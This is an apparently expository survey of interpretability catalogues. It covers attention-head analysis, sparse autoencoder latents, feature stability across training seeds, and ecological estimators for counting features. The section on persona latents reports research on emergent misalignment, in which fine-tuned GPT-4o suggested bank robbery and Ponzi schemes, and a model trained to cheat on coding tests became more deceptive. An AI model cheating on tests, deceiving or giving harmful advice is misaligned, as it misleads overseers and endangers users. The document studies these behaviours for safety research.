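The weights suggested how the head does this. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies W_Q and W_K, the average is −0.47, while for foreign cities it is close to zero. The head therefore gives a country's own cities low attention scores, so most of the attention goes elsewhere.

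After finding the mechanism, the researchers returned to the original examples and could explain only some of them. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected from the mechanism. Replacing it with each of the 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27, well above 0.08 but less than a third of the original value, so something else about "Ivory Coast" probably matters too. Other examples had nothing to do with places, and the researchers say they only partly understand this head.

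The public version of HeadVis would not have been enough for this investigation because it lacks two functions the researchers used, one for typing in new sentences and one for ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens.

### A head without a clear description

Anthropic's earlier research had linked a fourth head to choosing answers in multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. One was a sentiment classification task, and another was a dialogue between two speakers. The head always seemed to copy something the model had marked as relevant and was about to mention, but different latents marked it in each case.

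Principal component analysis showed a continuous cloud with no clusters. The researchers also took the latent for a correct answer and looked for others that the head treats similarly. They found more latents for relevant content, even though almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has a single general function, but they "aren't fully convinced". They had examined only a handful of examples and lacked a description precise enough to test on the rest.

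From these heads and earlier work, the researchers concluded that a narrow task rarely shows what a head does in general. The line-width task missed two behaviours of one head, and the multiple-choice task suggested too specific a function for another. This is the strongest argument for a catalogue over a single experiment, because a catalogue shows a unit's activity on text that nobody selected with a hypothesis in mind. The researchers didn't choose their heads at random, so it is less certain how often narrow tasks mislead.

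Users of the tool on Neuronpedia can also start from a score instead of an example. Lin and Chanin ranked the 192 heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B by how strongly they attend in the induction pattern, and quickly found one that helps the model repeat the name of a beetle, *Glenea anticepunctata*. Ranking finds more heads of a known type, whereas the rhyming head stood out because it broke the usual pattern.

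### Known and unknown names

A catalogue can contain hundreds of thousands of latents, too many to read one by one, so researchers usually rank them by a score and read only the pages for the top few. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Do I Know This Entity?* to investigate whether a model represents its own lack of knowledge. They asked Gemma 2 models questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model answered at least two questions correctly, and as unknown if it answered all of them incorrectly.

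The researchers then ran Gemma Scope's SAEs on the names. For each latent and each type of name, they calculated

s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

They kept each latent's lowest score across the four types, which favours latents that work for every type. A latent that scored 0.8 for players but 0.3 for songs, for example, would receive 0.3. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens. The top-scoring latent in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". The same method in reverse found one that responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

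The researchers tested whether the latents affect behaviour by asking the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Steering with the "unknown" latent made the model refuse almost every time, and removing that latent's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Steering with the "known" latent reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

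The researchers also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" latents were active more often on these titles and the "known" ones less often. The latents may still partly track how common a name is in text, since a model is likely to know common names.

The catalogue mainly gave the researchers a set of directions to test in every layer. Without a catalogue, they would have had to train SAEs or find candidate directions another way. Llama Scope also let them repeat the search on a model from a different company.

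A second search was for latents that activate differently before right and wrong answers. The best one, from an SAE for the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 73.2, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of one right and one wrong answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its feature page on Neuronpedia helped with interpreting it. The strongest examples there included a fire whose cause was still under investigation and a patient whose condition police had not disclosed, which suggested that the latent responds to missing information in general.

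### Latents that are active too often

Sun and colleagues started from activation density, a statistic on the feature pages. They wanted to test whether dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, were only by-products of training. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the result. If dense latents were only by-products, the new SAE should have developed its own, but it learned almost none. Removing the same number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. They used Gemma Scope to study what dense latents do in every layer of the model.

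Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others, in layer 25, promote or suppress words by their first letter. For example, R is the first letter of 98 of the 100 tokens that latent 15287 affects most. Sun and colleagues checked whether at least 90% of the tokens each latent in that layer affects most share an initial, and found 114 of these "alphabet latents". Only 21 of them were dense, but they made up 20% of the layer's dense latents.

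Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so a catalogue may have two pages for one quantity. For some pairs, the meaning seems to change from one text to another. Latents 7541 and 2009 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards each latent in turn and used a judge model to decide which latent's examples the result resembled. The answer was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts.

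If this interpretation is right, no fixed description will fit these latents. The researchers acknowledge that they might instead have a constant meaning that is hard to put into words. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several features.

### Persona latents

OpenAI used a private dictionary to investigate emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, the researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

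In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They gave the model 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training and selected the 1,000 latents whose average activation increased most. They then steered the original model with each latent and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

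The latent with the strongest effect was active mainly in quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine were active in sarcastic text. The individual tokens that activated these latents often had no obvious connection to their themes, so a reader looking only at highlighted words would probably have missed them.

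Behavioural tests had already shown that the harmful training affected answers on unrelated subjects. The dictionary added a possible reason. The training may strengthen the model's existing representation of a bad character, and such a character would give bad advice about cars too. This explanation is more than a label for the result because it led to the steering experiments, which could have failed.

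The latent might also help detect problems early. Its activation increased substantially when only 5% of the training examples were malicious code or bad health advice, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when bad health advice made up 25% of the examples, or malicious code 75%. The increase at 5% could be a false alarm if the model is harmless. However, the latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

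Wang and colleagues described their investigation as relatively straightforward because they already knew which behaviour to explain and could reproduce it easily. When they used only the training examples, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. A researcher who didn't know about the misalignment might have found them by reading 100 entries, but Wang and colleagues did not establish how that researcher would know which of the 100 mattered.

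### Proteins and genomes

Experts have already annotated many protein and DNA sequences, which gives researchers a way to check catalogue entries that they usually lack for ordinary text. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, a model that processes the amino acids in a protein as a language model processes the tokens in a text. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, and each SAE has 10,240 latents. They put the results in a public browser and compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of reviewed protein annotations.

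Scoring each amino acid separately would underrate very specific latents. Latent 7653 is active at just two positions in a protein region called a tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. All its activations in the test set fell within these domains, but they covered only 1.1% of the domains' amino acids, for an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere in it, which raised the score to 1. This standard is generous, though false activations still lower the score.

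By this measure, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched a concept with an F1 score above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latents matched these concepts, though hundreds still matched individual amino acids. This control matters because the description scores that Heap and colleagues studied often fail a similar control.

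Some apparent errors turned out to be missing database labels. Latent 939 marks a position in a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and the exception had a similar sequence. InterPro, another protein database, confirmed that this protein contains a Nudix motif. Another latent pointed to a missing label for a peptidase S1 domain, which InterPro also confirmed. A third suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but nobody had validated this prediction.

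Simon and Zou checked two predictions against existing records, and both were correct. Because the information was already recorded, the latents revealed gaps in Swiss-Prot but no new biology. InterPro confirmed only that each protein contains the motif or domain somewhere. They don't report how many unlabelled activations turned out to be mistakes, so the two successes don't provide an accuracy rate.

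The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on layer 26 of Evo 2, a DNA sequence model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, and found latents for genes, protein structures and prophages, which are viral sequences inside bacterial DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows selected latents on 100 bacterial genomes and ranks them by how well they match known concepts. This makes the catalogue easy to check but leaves out the latents that match no known concept, which are the most likely to lead to new biology.

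Because the prophage latent has a number, f/19746, other researchers could test the same one. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, compares it with other methods. The latent marked prophages clearly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, was 0.636, while a neural network classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The latent therefore does detect prophages, but less reliably than a few clear examples would suggest.

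### Unpublished searches

All these cases became public because someone found something, so we can't infer from them how often browsing a catalogue leads to a discovery. If ten researchers each spent a week browsing and five made a discovery worth publishing, the success rate would be 50%. If 500 did so and five succeeded, it would be 1%, but readers would still see five papers.

Selection also happens within a study. *Interpreting Evo 2* reports that Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers and focused on layer 26 because it had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. Ferrando and colleagues picked the best latent from a very large number, some of which will score well on any sample by chance. To guard against this, they chose latents using one set of names and tested them on another. Simon and Zou also used separate data. These precautions make individual findings more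 credible, but they can't show how many similar searches found nothing.

Luger and colleagues report that they found the head with three behaviours "without much searching", and that a few hours in HeadVis are often enough to find a good example of a theoretical problem. This is useful evidence, but it comes from experts using a tool they built, and they don't say how many heads they looked at and abandoned. Google Research was more open about failures in its Activation Atlas work, reporting that many comparisons produce nothing like the baseball patch.

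To measure the success rate, researchers could draw entries at random, set a time limit for investigating each one, and publish every outcome. A second group with the same time but no catalogue would show how many of the discoveries depended on the catalogue. None of the studies here did this, so they show that a catalogue can lead to a discovery but not how often.

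## Whether a second survey finds the same features

The latent for unknown names and the latent for prophages are each a numbered entry in a particular SAE. If such an entry corresponds to something in the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should have a matching latent. If it has none, the entry may partly reflect chance in the first training run. Researchers can apply this test to every entry in a catalogue because it doesn't depend on anyone's description of a latent.

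An SAE starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in their seeds, but shared just 42% of their latents.

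### Matching latents between runs

Because latent numbers are arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two latents in SAE A have these similarities to two latents in SAE B:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
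| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Both A1 and A2 are closest to B1. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.20. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

The researchers matched the latents once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which chance matches should rarely meet because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this by rotating one SAE's dictionary at random, after which no pair reached 0.7.

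The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly with more runs. Among nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A reader could not tell from an ordinary feature page that a second run had failed to find the first latent.

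Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite had the same seed, so researchers can't use the suite to measure how much its entries depend on the seed. McDougall and colleagues included extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 for four layers of each model, but only for one combination of width and sparsity. Users can check whether latents recur in that configuration, but not whether wider dictionaries are less stable. For the 2026 studies discussed below, researchers trained their own SAEs.

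### Stable and unstable latents

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how likely each latent is to recur. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. Their percentages aren't directly comparable with the 42% and 30% above, because they compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to share the same match.

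They also compared types of SAE, each with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several different numbers of active latents. The ReLU SAE was the most stable but had the worst reconstructions. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the larger TopK setting with about a third as many unstable latents, though it needed more active latents. This is some evidence in favour of Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs over Qwen-Scope's TopK ones, but it comes from one layer of a small model, so the same gap may not exist between the two suites.

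Stability also varies between layers and models. With TopK SAEs of the same width, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 21.9% in layer 4 to 3.1% in layer 10. In three layers of Gemma 2 2B, it was between 0.5% and 4.2%. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents, but the newer results are mixed. Increasing the width to 65,536 latents lowered the unstable share in layer 4 of GPT-2 to 8.8% but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

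Allowing more latents to be active at once made TopK SAEs less stable in all three studies. The largest drop was in Pythia-70M, where Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. Most latents in the last SAE never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

Longer training helps up to a point, and in GPT-2 the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict match, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a catalogue's entries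 will recur. Some of the weaker matches paired latents with nothing obvious in common, such as one for medical topics and one for mathematical expressions and code.

All three studies of seeds used the same data order in every run. Another laboratory would probably use a different order and different text, so the results may overstate how well two independent catalogues would agree.

Unstable latents matter less to the model than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of each kind, taking four times as many unstable latents because those are active less often. Removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less.

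Although the individual directions of unstable latents seldom recur, together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can correctly describe every point on a flat surface using different pairs of axes. In an artificial dataset with 20 features in a single plane, latents for those features had only about a 25% chance of recurring. The researchers acknowledge that this effect may not explain every unstable latent in a real model. Where it does, a catalogue page for the whole region would be more reproducible than a page for each latent.

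### Splitting and absorption

Differences between narrow and wide SAEs are more systematic. Wider SAEs often split a general latent into several specific ones. In a related effect called feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive on some inputs it should respond to because a more specific latent activates instead. In an example Paulo and Belrose take from Chanin and colleagues (2024), a latent for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because the SAE also has a latent for "lion".

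Absorption happens because it lowers the training loss. If a general "starts with L" latent and a "lion" latent are both active on "lion", the sparsity penalty applies to both. If the "lion" latent's direction also includes the direction for the letter L, that latent is enough on its own. The general latent's page would then be misleading, since its strongest examples would all start with L and nothing would show that it stays inactive on "lion".

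Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, observed both effects in SAEs for a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They looked for latents that respond to the initial letter "a", and measured how often each was active for different two-letter beginnings:

| Latents in SAE | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
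| 512 | 108, general | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 1457, general | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | 1794, "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 413, "ap" | 0% | 0.3% | 89% | 0% |

In the wider SAE, the general latent was usually inactive on "ab" and "ap", which had latents of their own. The "ab" latent's direction combined 0.85 of an "ab" direction with 0.36 of a general "a" direction, as the explanation of absorption predicts.

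A good general latent for "a" returned in much wider SAEs. The temporary loss disappeared when the researchers allowed the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest ones, so the main cause may be an overly strict sparsity limit. But loosening the limit also made TopK SAEs less stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose used the same contrast to argue that absorption isn't the main reason for disagreement between seeds.

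### Whether there is one correct list

Splitting raises the question of whether any SAE width produces the right set of entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that SAEs do not find a single correct ("canonical") list of basic parts. They merged latents from SAEs of different widths, a technique known as stitching, and trained meta-SAEs, which break one SAE's latents down into more specific features. A latent that can be broken down this way isn't a basic part. McDougall and colleagues also note that narrow SAEs entirely miss some features that wider SAEs capture.

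Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of features from one fixed set, which they call atomic features. They prove that, if these features occur in enough different combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many entries for some inputs. They illustrate this with an invented word, "sidewalktree". The word saves space if trees and sidewalks usually appear together, but describing a lone tree would take a second word to remove the sidewalk.

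They also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs should recover the most common atomic features first and add rarer ones as they get wider. Two of their tests support this:

- About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of five wider SAEs, up to 131,072 latents.
- SAEs trained on different text collections shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Dictionaries from principal component analysis shared at most 15%.

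These results are good evidence that wider SAEs don't simply replace general latents with specific ones. They provide much less evidence about most entries in a large catalogue, because 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or roughly 2% of the widest SAE. The tests also covered only embedding models, whereas most language-model catalogues cover activations at every token. Success in these tests doesn't prove that atomic features exist.

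Even in this theory, related features leave some ambiguity. Suppose that "lion" is never active without "starts with L". Let z be the strength of each feature, a its direction, and c any positive number. Then

z_L a_L + z_lion a_lion = (z_L + c z_lion) a_L + z_lion (a_lion − c a_L)

Both sides give the same activation with the same two features active, but they use different directions for "lion". Two SAEs could therefore have "lion" latents whose pages show the same examples, while a cosine test counts them as different. The difference would still matter for steering a model, because adding each direction would change the model's activations differently.

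### Making catalogues more stable

Matryoshka training is a response to splitting and absorption. The SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of latents and then with larger groups that include it. The loss adds up the errors:

L = Σ_g ‖x − x̂_g‖²

where x̂_g is the reconstruction from group g. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues used with 16,384 latents, the groups contain the first 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and finally all of the latents. If a general L latent among the first 512 were inactive on "lion" and only a later latent covered it, the first reconstruction would have a larger error. This discourages absorption between groups, but not within a group. McDougall and colleagues still list whether Matryoshka training resolves splitting as an open question.

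Other methods restrict the solutions that an SAE can reach. Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to patterns derived from the training data. They were developed for vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions from them on text. The same team also gave more weight to directions in which activations vary little, which reduced instability but made reconstruction substantially worse. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a constraint on the SAE's weights instead. It measures agreement between seeds in several ways, including the average similarity of the best matches and the strict count of shared latents. Using both measures is sensible because a method could raise the average without producing many more close matches.

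Merging several runs has given the best results so far. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the merged SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average description score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE, though it did slightly worse on two tests that remove selected latents. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to publish one. The method also tends to keep latents that SAEs learn easily, so a merged catalogue could leave out rare features that the model uses.

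### Comparing different models

Researchers can compare latents from two models by running the same text through both and checking whether the latents are active in the same places. They can't directly compare the latents' directions, because each model has its own activation space. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2025) identified corresponding latents in language models with different architectures.

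A 2024 study by Lan and colleagues, cited by Lim and colleagues, compared whole sets of latents and found that SAE feature spaces are similar across models, especially in the middle layers. This is weaker evidence than a match between individual entries, because two catalogues could have a similar overall structure even if many entries in one had no counterpart in the other.

### Deciding which entries to cite

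Few catalogue makers have the resources to train dozens of SAEs for every layer. Lim and colleagues developed a method that predicts whether a latent is stable using six statistics from a single SAE. It distinguished stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single statistic was a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, with an AUROC of 0.816. Activation frequency, which many feature pages already show, reached only 0.610.

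Latents with close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They checked that these weren't accidental matches with another nearby direction. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, but the second-best matches were not. A predictor of recurrence trained on Pythia-70M also worked on GPT-2 Small, with an AUROC of 0.772, after the researchers rescaled the statistics. They left out latents that recurred in only some runs, so the predictor would probably do worse on a full catalogue. Even so, a rough estimate of whether each latent will recur would make a catalogue's pages more useful.

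The wording of a latent's description can also indicate whether the latent is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents but only 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of descriptions of unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. In a test of 100 latents, GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. A latent whose description concerns a fragment of spelling therefore deserves extra checking before anyone cites it.

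Researchers can reasonably cite an entry as a fact about the network if a similar latent recurs across several seeds, and more confidently if it also recurs at other widths and with other training text. An entry that nobody has checked this way is still usable, but the citation should limit the claim to the SAE it comes from. Steering experiments with such an entry remain valid, because adding a direction to a model has the same effect however many SAEs contain it. The least reliable inference is that the network lacks a feature because a search of the entries didn't find it, since a single run leaves out many interpretable latents that another run would find.

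## Estimating how many features a network has

If a single training run leaves out many interpretable latents, a catalogue's users will want to know how many features the network has. They can't infer this from the number of latents, because whoever trains the SAE chooses that number.

Theory sets only a very loose limit. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if later layers must be able to read each one with a linear calculation. A network may use only a small part of this capacity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a guess of about 67 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. The guess assumes that the model's residual stream has about 8,200 dimensions and that a model can know roughly the square of that number of things. It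 deserves little weight, because Anthropic has not published the model's size and the true number could differ from the square by a large constant factor.

### How ecologists count unseen species

Ecologists who survey a forest can estimate how many species they missed. The simplest tool is a discovery curve, which plots the number of species found against the number of animals seen. It rises steeply at first, then flattens as most sightings become repeats. If the curve is still climbing at the end of the survey, many species remain unseen.

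Two formulas make this more precise, and both rely on the rarest species in the sample. Let n be the number of sightings, S_obs the number of species seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/n

Coverage is the share of all animals in the forest that belong to species already on the list. The chance that the next sighting will be a new species is one minus coverage, and f₁/n estimates it. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) uses the same ratio to estimate the probability of unseen species.

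The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate of the number of species in *Nonparametric estimation of the number of classes in a population*. Ecologists call it Chao1:

S = S_obs + f₁²/(2f₂)

Suppose a survey has 10,000 sightings of 900 species, with 120 species seen once and 40 seen twice. Coverage is 1 − 120/10,000, or 98.8%. Chao1 gives 900 + 120²/80, or 1,080 species. The survey has therefore missed at least a sixth of the species, although only about one animal in 80 belongs to a species it missed. Similarly, a catalogue could cover nearly all the feature activity in ordinary text and still lack entries for many rare features.

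The "at least" comes from the way the formula works. If species i turns up μᵢ times on average, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the expected numbers of species seen zero times, once and twice satisfy

f₀ = Σe^(−μᵢ), f₁ = Σμᵢe^(−μᵢ), 2f₂ = Σμᵢ²e^(−μᵢ)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, so the number of unseen species, f₀, is at least f₁²/(2f₂). This bound is exact only when every species is equally common. When some species are much rarer than others, as they usually are, the true number can be far higher.

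The method has spread beyond ecology. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) cites *Forgotten books*, a study in *Science* in which Chao and others applied unseen-species models to the survival of culture.

### Training runs as surveys

A variant called Chao2 suits catalogues better because it uses repeated surveys and asks only whether each survey found a species. For m surveys, it is

S = S_obs + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

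where Q₁ is the number of species found in exactly one survey and Q₂ the number found in exactly two. To apply it to a network, we can treat each SAE training run as a survey and each set of matching latents as a species. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for SAE latents, although the necessary data exist.

For two runs, the formula becomes very simple. If each SAE has W latents and they share a fraction s, then Q₂ = sW, Q₁ = 2(1 − s)W and S_obs = (2 − s)W. Putting these into Chao2 gives

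S = W/s

For Paulo and Belrose's pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, W is 32,768 and s is 0.42, which gives an estimate of about 78,000 features. Their pair for Llama 3 8B gives about 437,000.

The larger experiment suggests that the estimate for Pythia-160M is too low. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. If each SAE had 32,768 latents, about 103,000 latents were found only once, which already exceeds the estimated total. Chao2 gives a lower bound, so this isn't a contradiction, but the bound is nearly useless. By the Good–Turing argument, a tenth SAE would add more than 11,000 new latents.

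The discovery curve may never flatten. Paulo and Belrose found that a power law with a constant offset fitted the slow fall in unmatched latents much better than one without. A permanent offset would mean that every new run adds a similar number of new latents. Nine runs are too few to establish this, but the total shows no sign of levelling off across them.

These results are better explained by a failure of the method's assumptions than by an endless supply of features. To count species, a surveyor must be able to tell whether two animals belong to the same one. Matching latents by cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a consistent way to tell whether two latents are the same feature. Suppose three latents point at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and a similarity of at least 0.7 counts as a match. The middle one matches both of the others (cos 40° ≈ 0.77), but they don't match each other (cos 80° ≈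 0.17). Gerasimov and colleagues built their pool of unique latents by going through the latents in order and adding each one that matched nothing already in the pool. That procedure keeps two of these three latents if it starts with the one at 0 degrees, but only one if it starts with the one at 40 degrees.

The population also has to stay the same from one survey to the next, but changing the SAE's width can split or merge latents. The estimate W/s grows with W, so unless the shared fraction s rises in proportion, the estimate depends largely on the width the trainer chose. It also depends on the sparsity setting. If we treat the stable shares that Lim and colleagues measured for Pythia-70M as values of s, the estimate for this same network is 1.6 times the dictionary width with 64 active latents, 1.8 times with 128, and 29 times with 256.

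A more serious problem is that a latent found only once may not be a rare feature. Most latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment recurred in nearly every run, a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. Since the unstable group seems to consist partly of different descriptions of one shared region, Chao2 would count each description as a separate feature. The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Unstable latents dominated there, so Chao2 would give an enormous estimate of the number of features.

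An estimate from repeated runs can also be too low. If a feature has a form that an SAE can't represent, every run will miss it, regardless of the seed.

A good first step would be to test the estimators on data with a known number of features. Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial dataset has 100, including the 20 in a single plane that seldom recur. An estimator that doesn't return about 100 here shouldn't be trusted on a language model. The estimators may also need adapting, because a token activates many latents at once, unlike an animal sighting, which records one animal. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) addresses samples that can each contain several features.

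### An effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a different idea that ecologists also know. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and then

F = e^H, where H = −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when activation is spread more evenly. If four latents have equal shares, F is 4. If three latents have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, F is about 2.8. Ecologists use the same formula, one of a family called Hill numbers, to measure the diversity of a habitat where some species are much more common than others.

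The researchers interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference. In toy models, where the true value is known, their measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. They also report that, with an appropriate sparsity penalty, F converges as the dictionary gets wider, which is an advantage over counting latents.

But rare features have almost no effect on F, so F is not a count of features. A latent with a millionth of the total activation adds about 0.000014 to H, which raises F by about 0.0014%. A thousand such latents would raise it by about 1.4%. F measures how widely a layer spreads its activity, and two layers with the same F could have very different numbers of rare features.

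### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

The best direct evidence about missing features comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
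| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. This gap may reflect how the dictionaries were trained rather than a limit on the number of features in the network. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, describes changes that left few dead latents even in its largest SAEs. One of these changes, which Gerasimov and colleagues also used, trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. Some latents that appear dead may also just activate rarely, like some of those with a density of zero on their feature pages.

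Dictionaries with more live latents didn't always cover more subjects. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. But the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no obvious counterpart in the smallest.

To measure coverage, Templeton and colleagues started from lists of things the model had learned about. They gave the model a short text ending with a name, took the five most active latents at the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description specifically identified the named thing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

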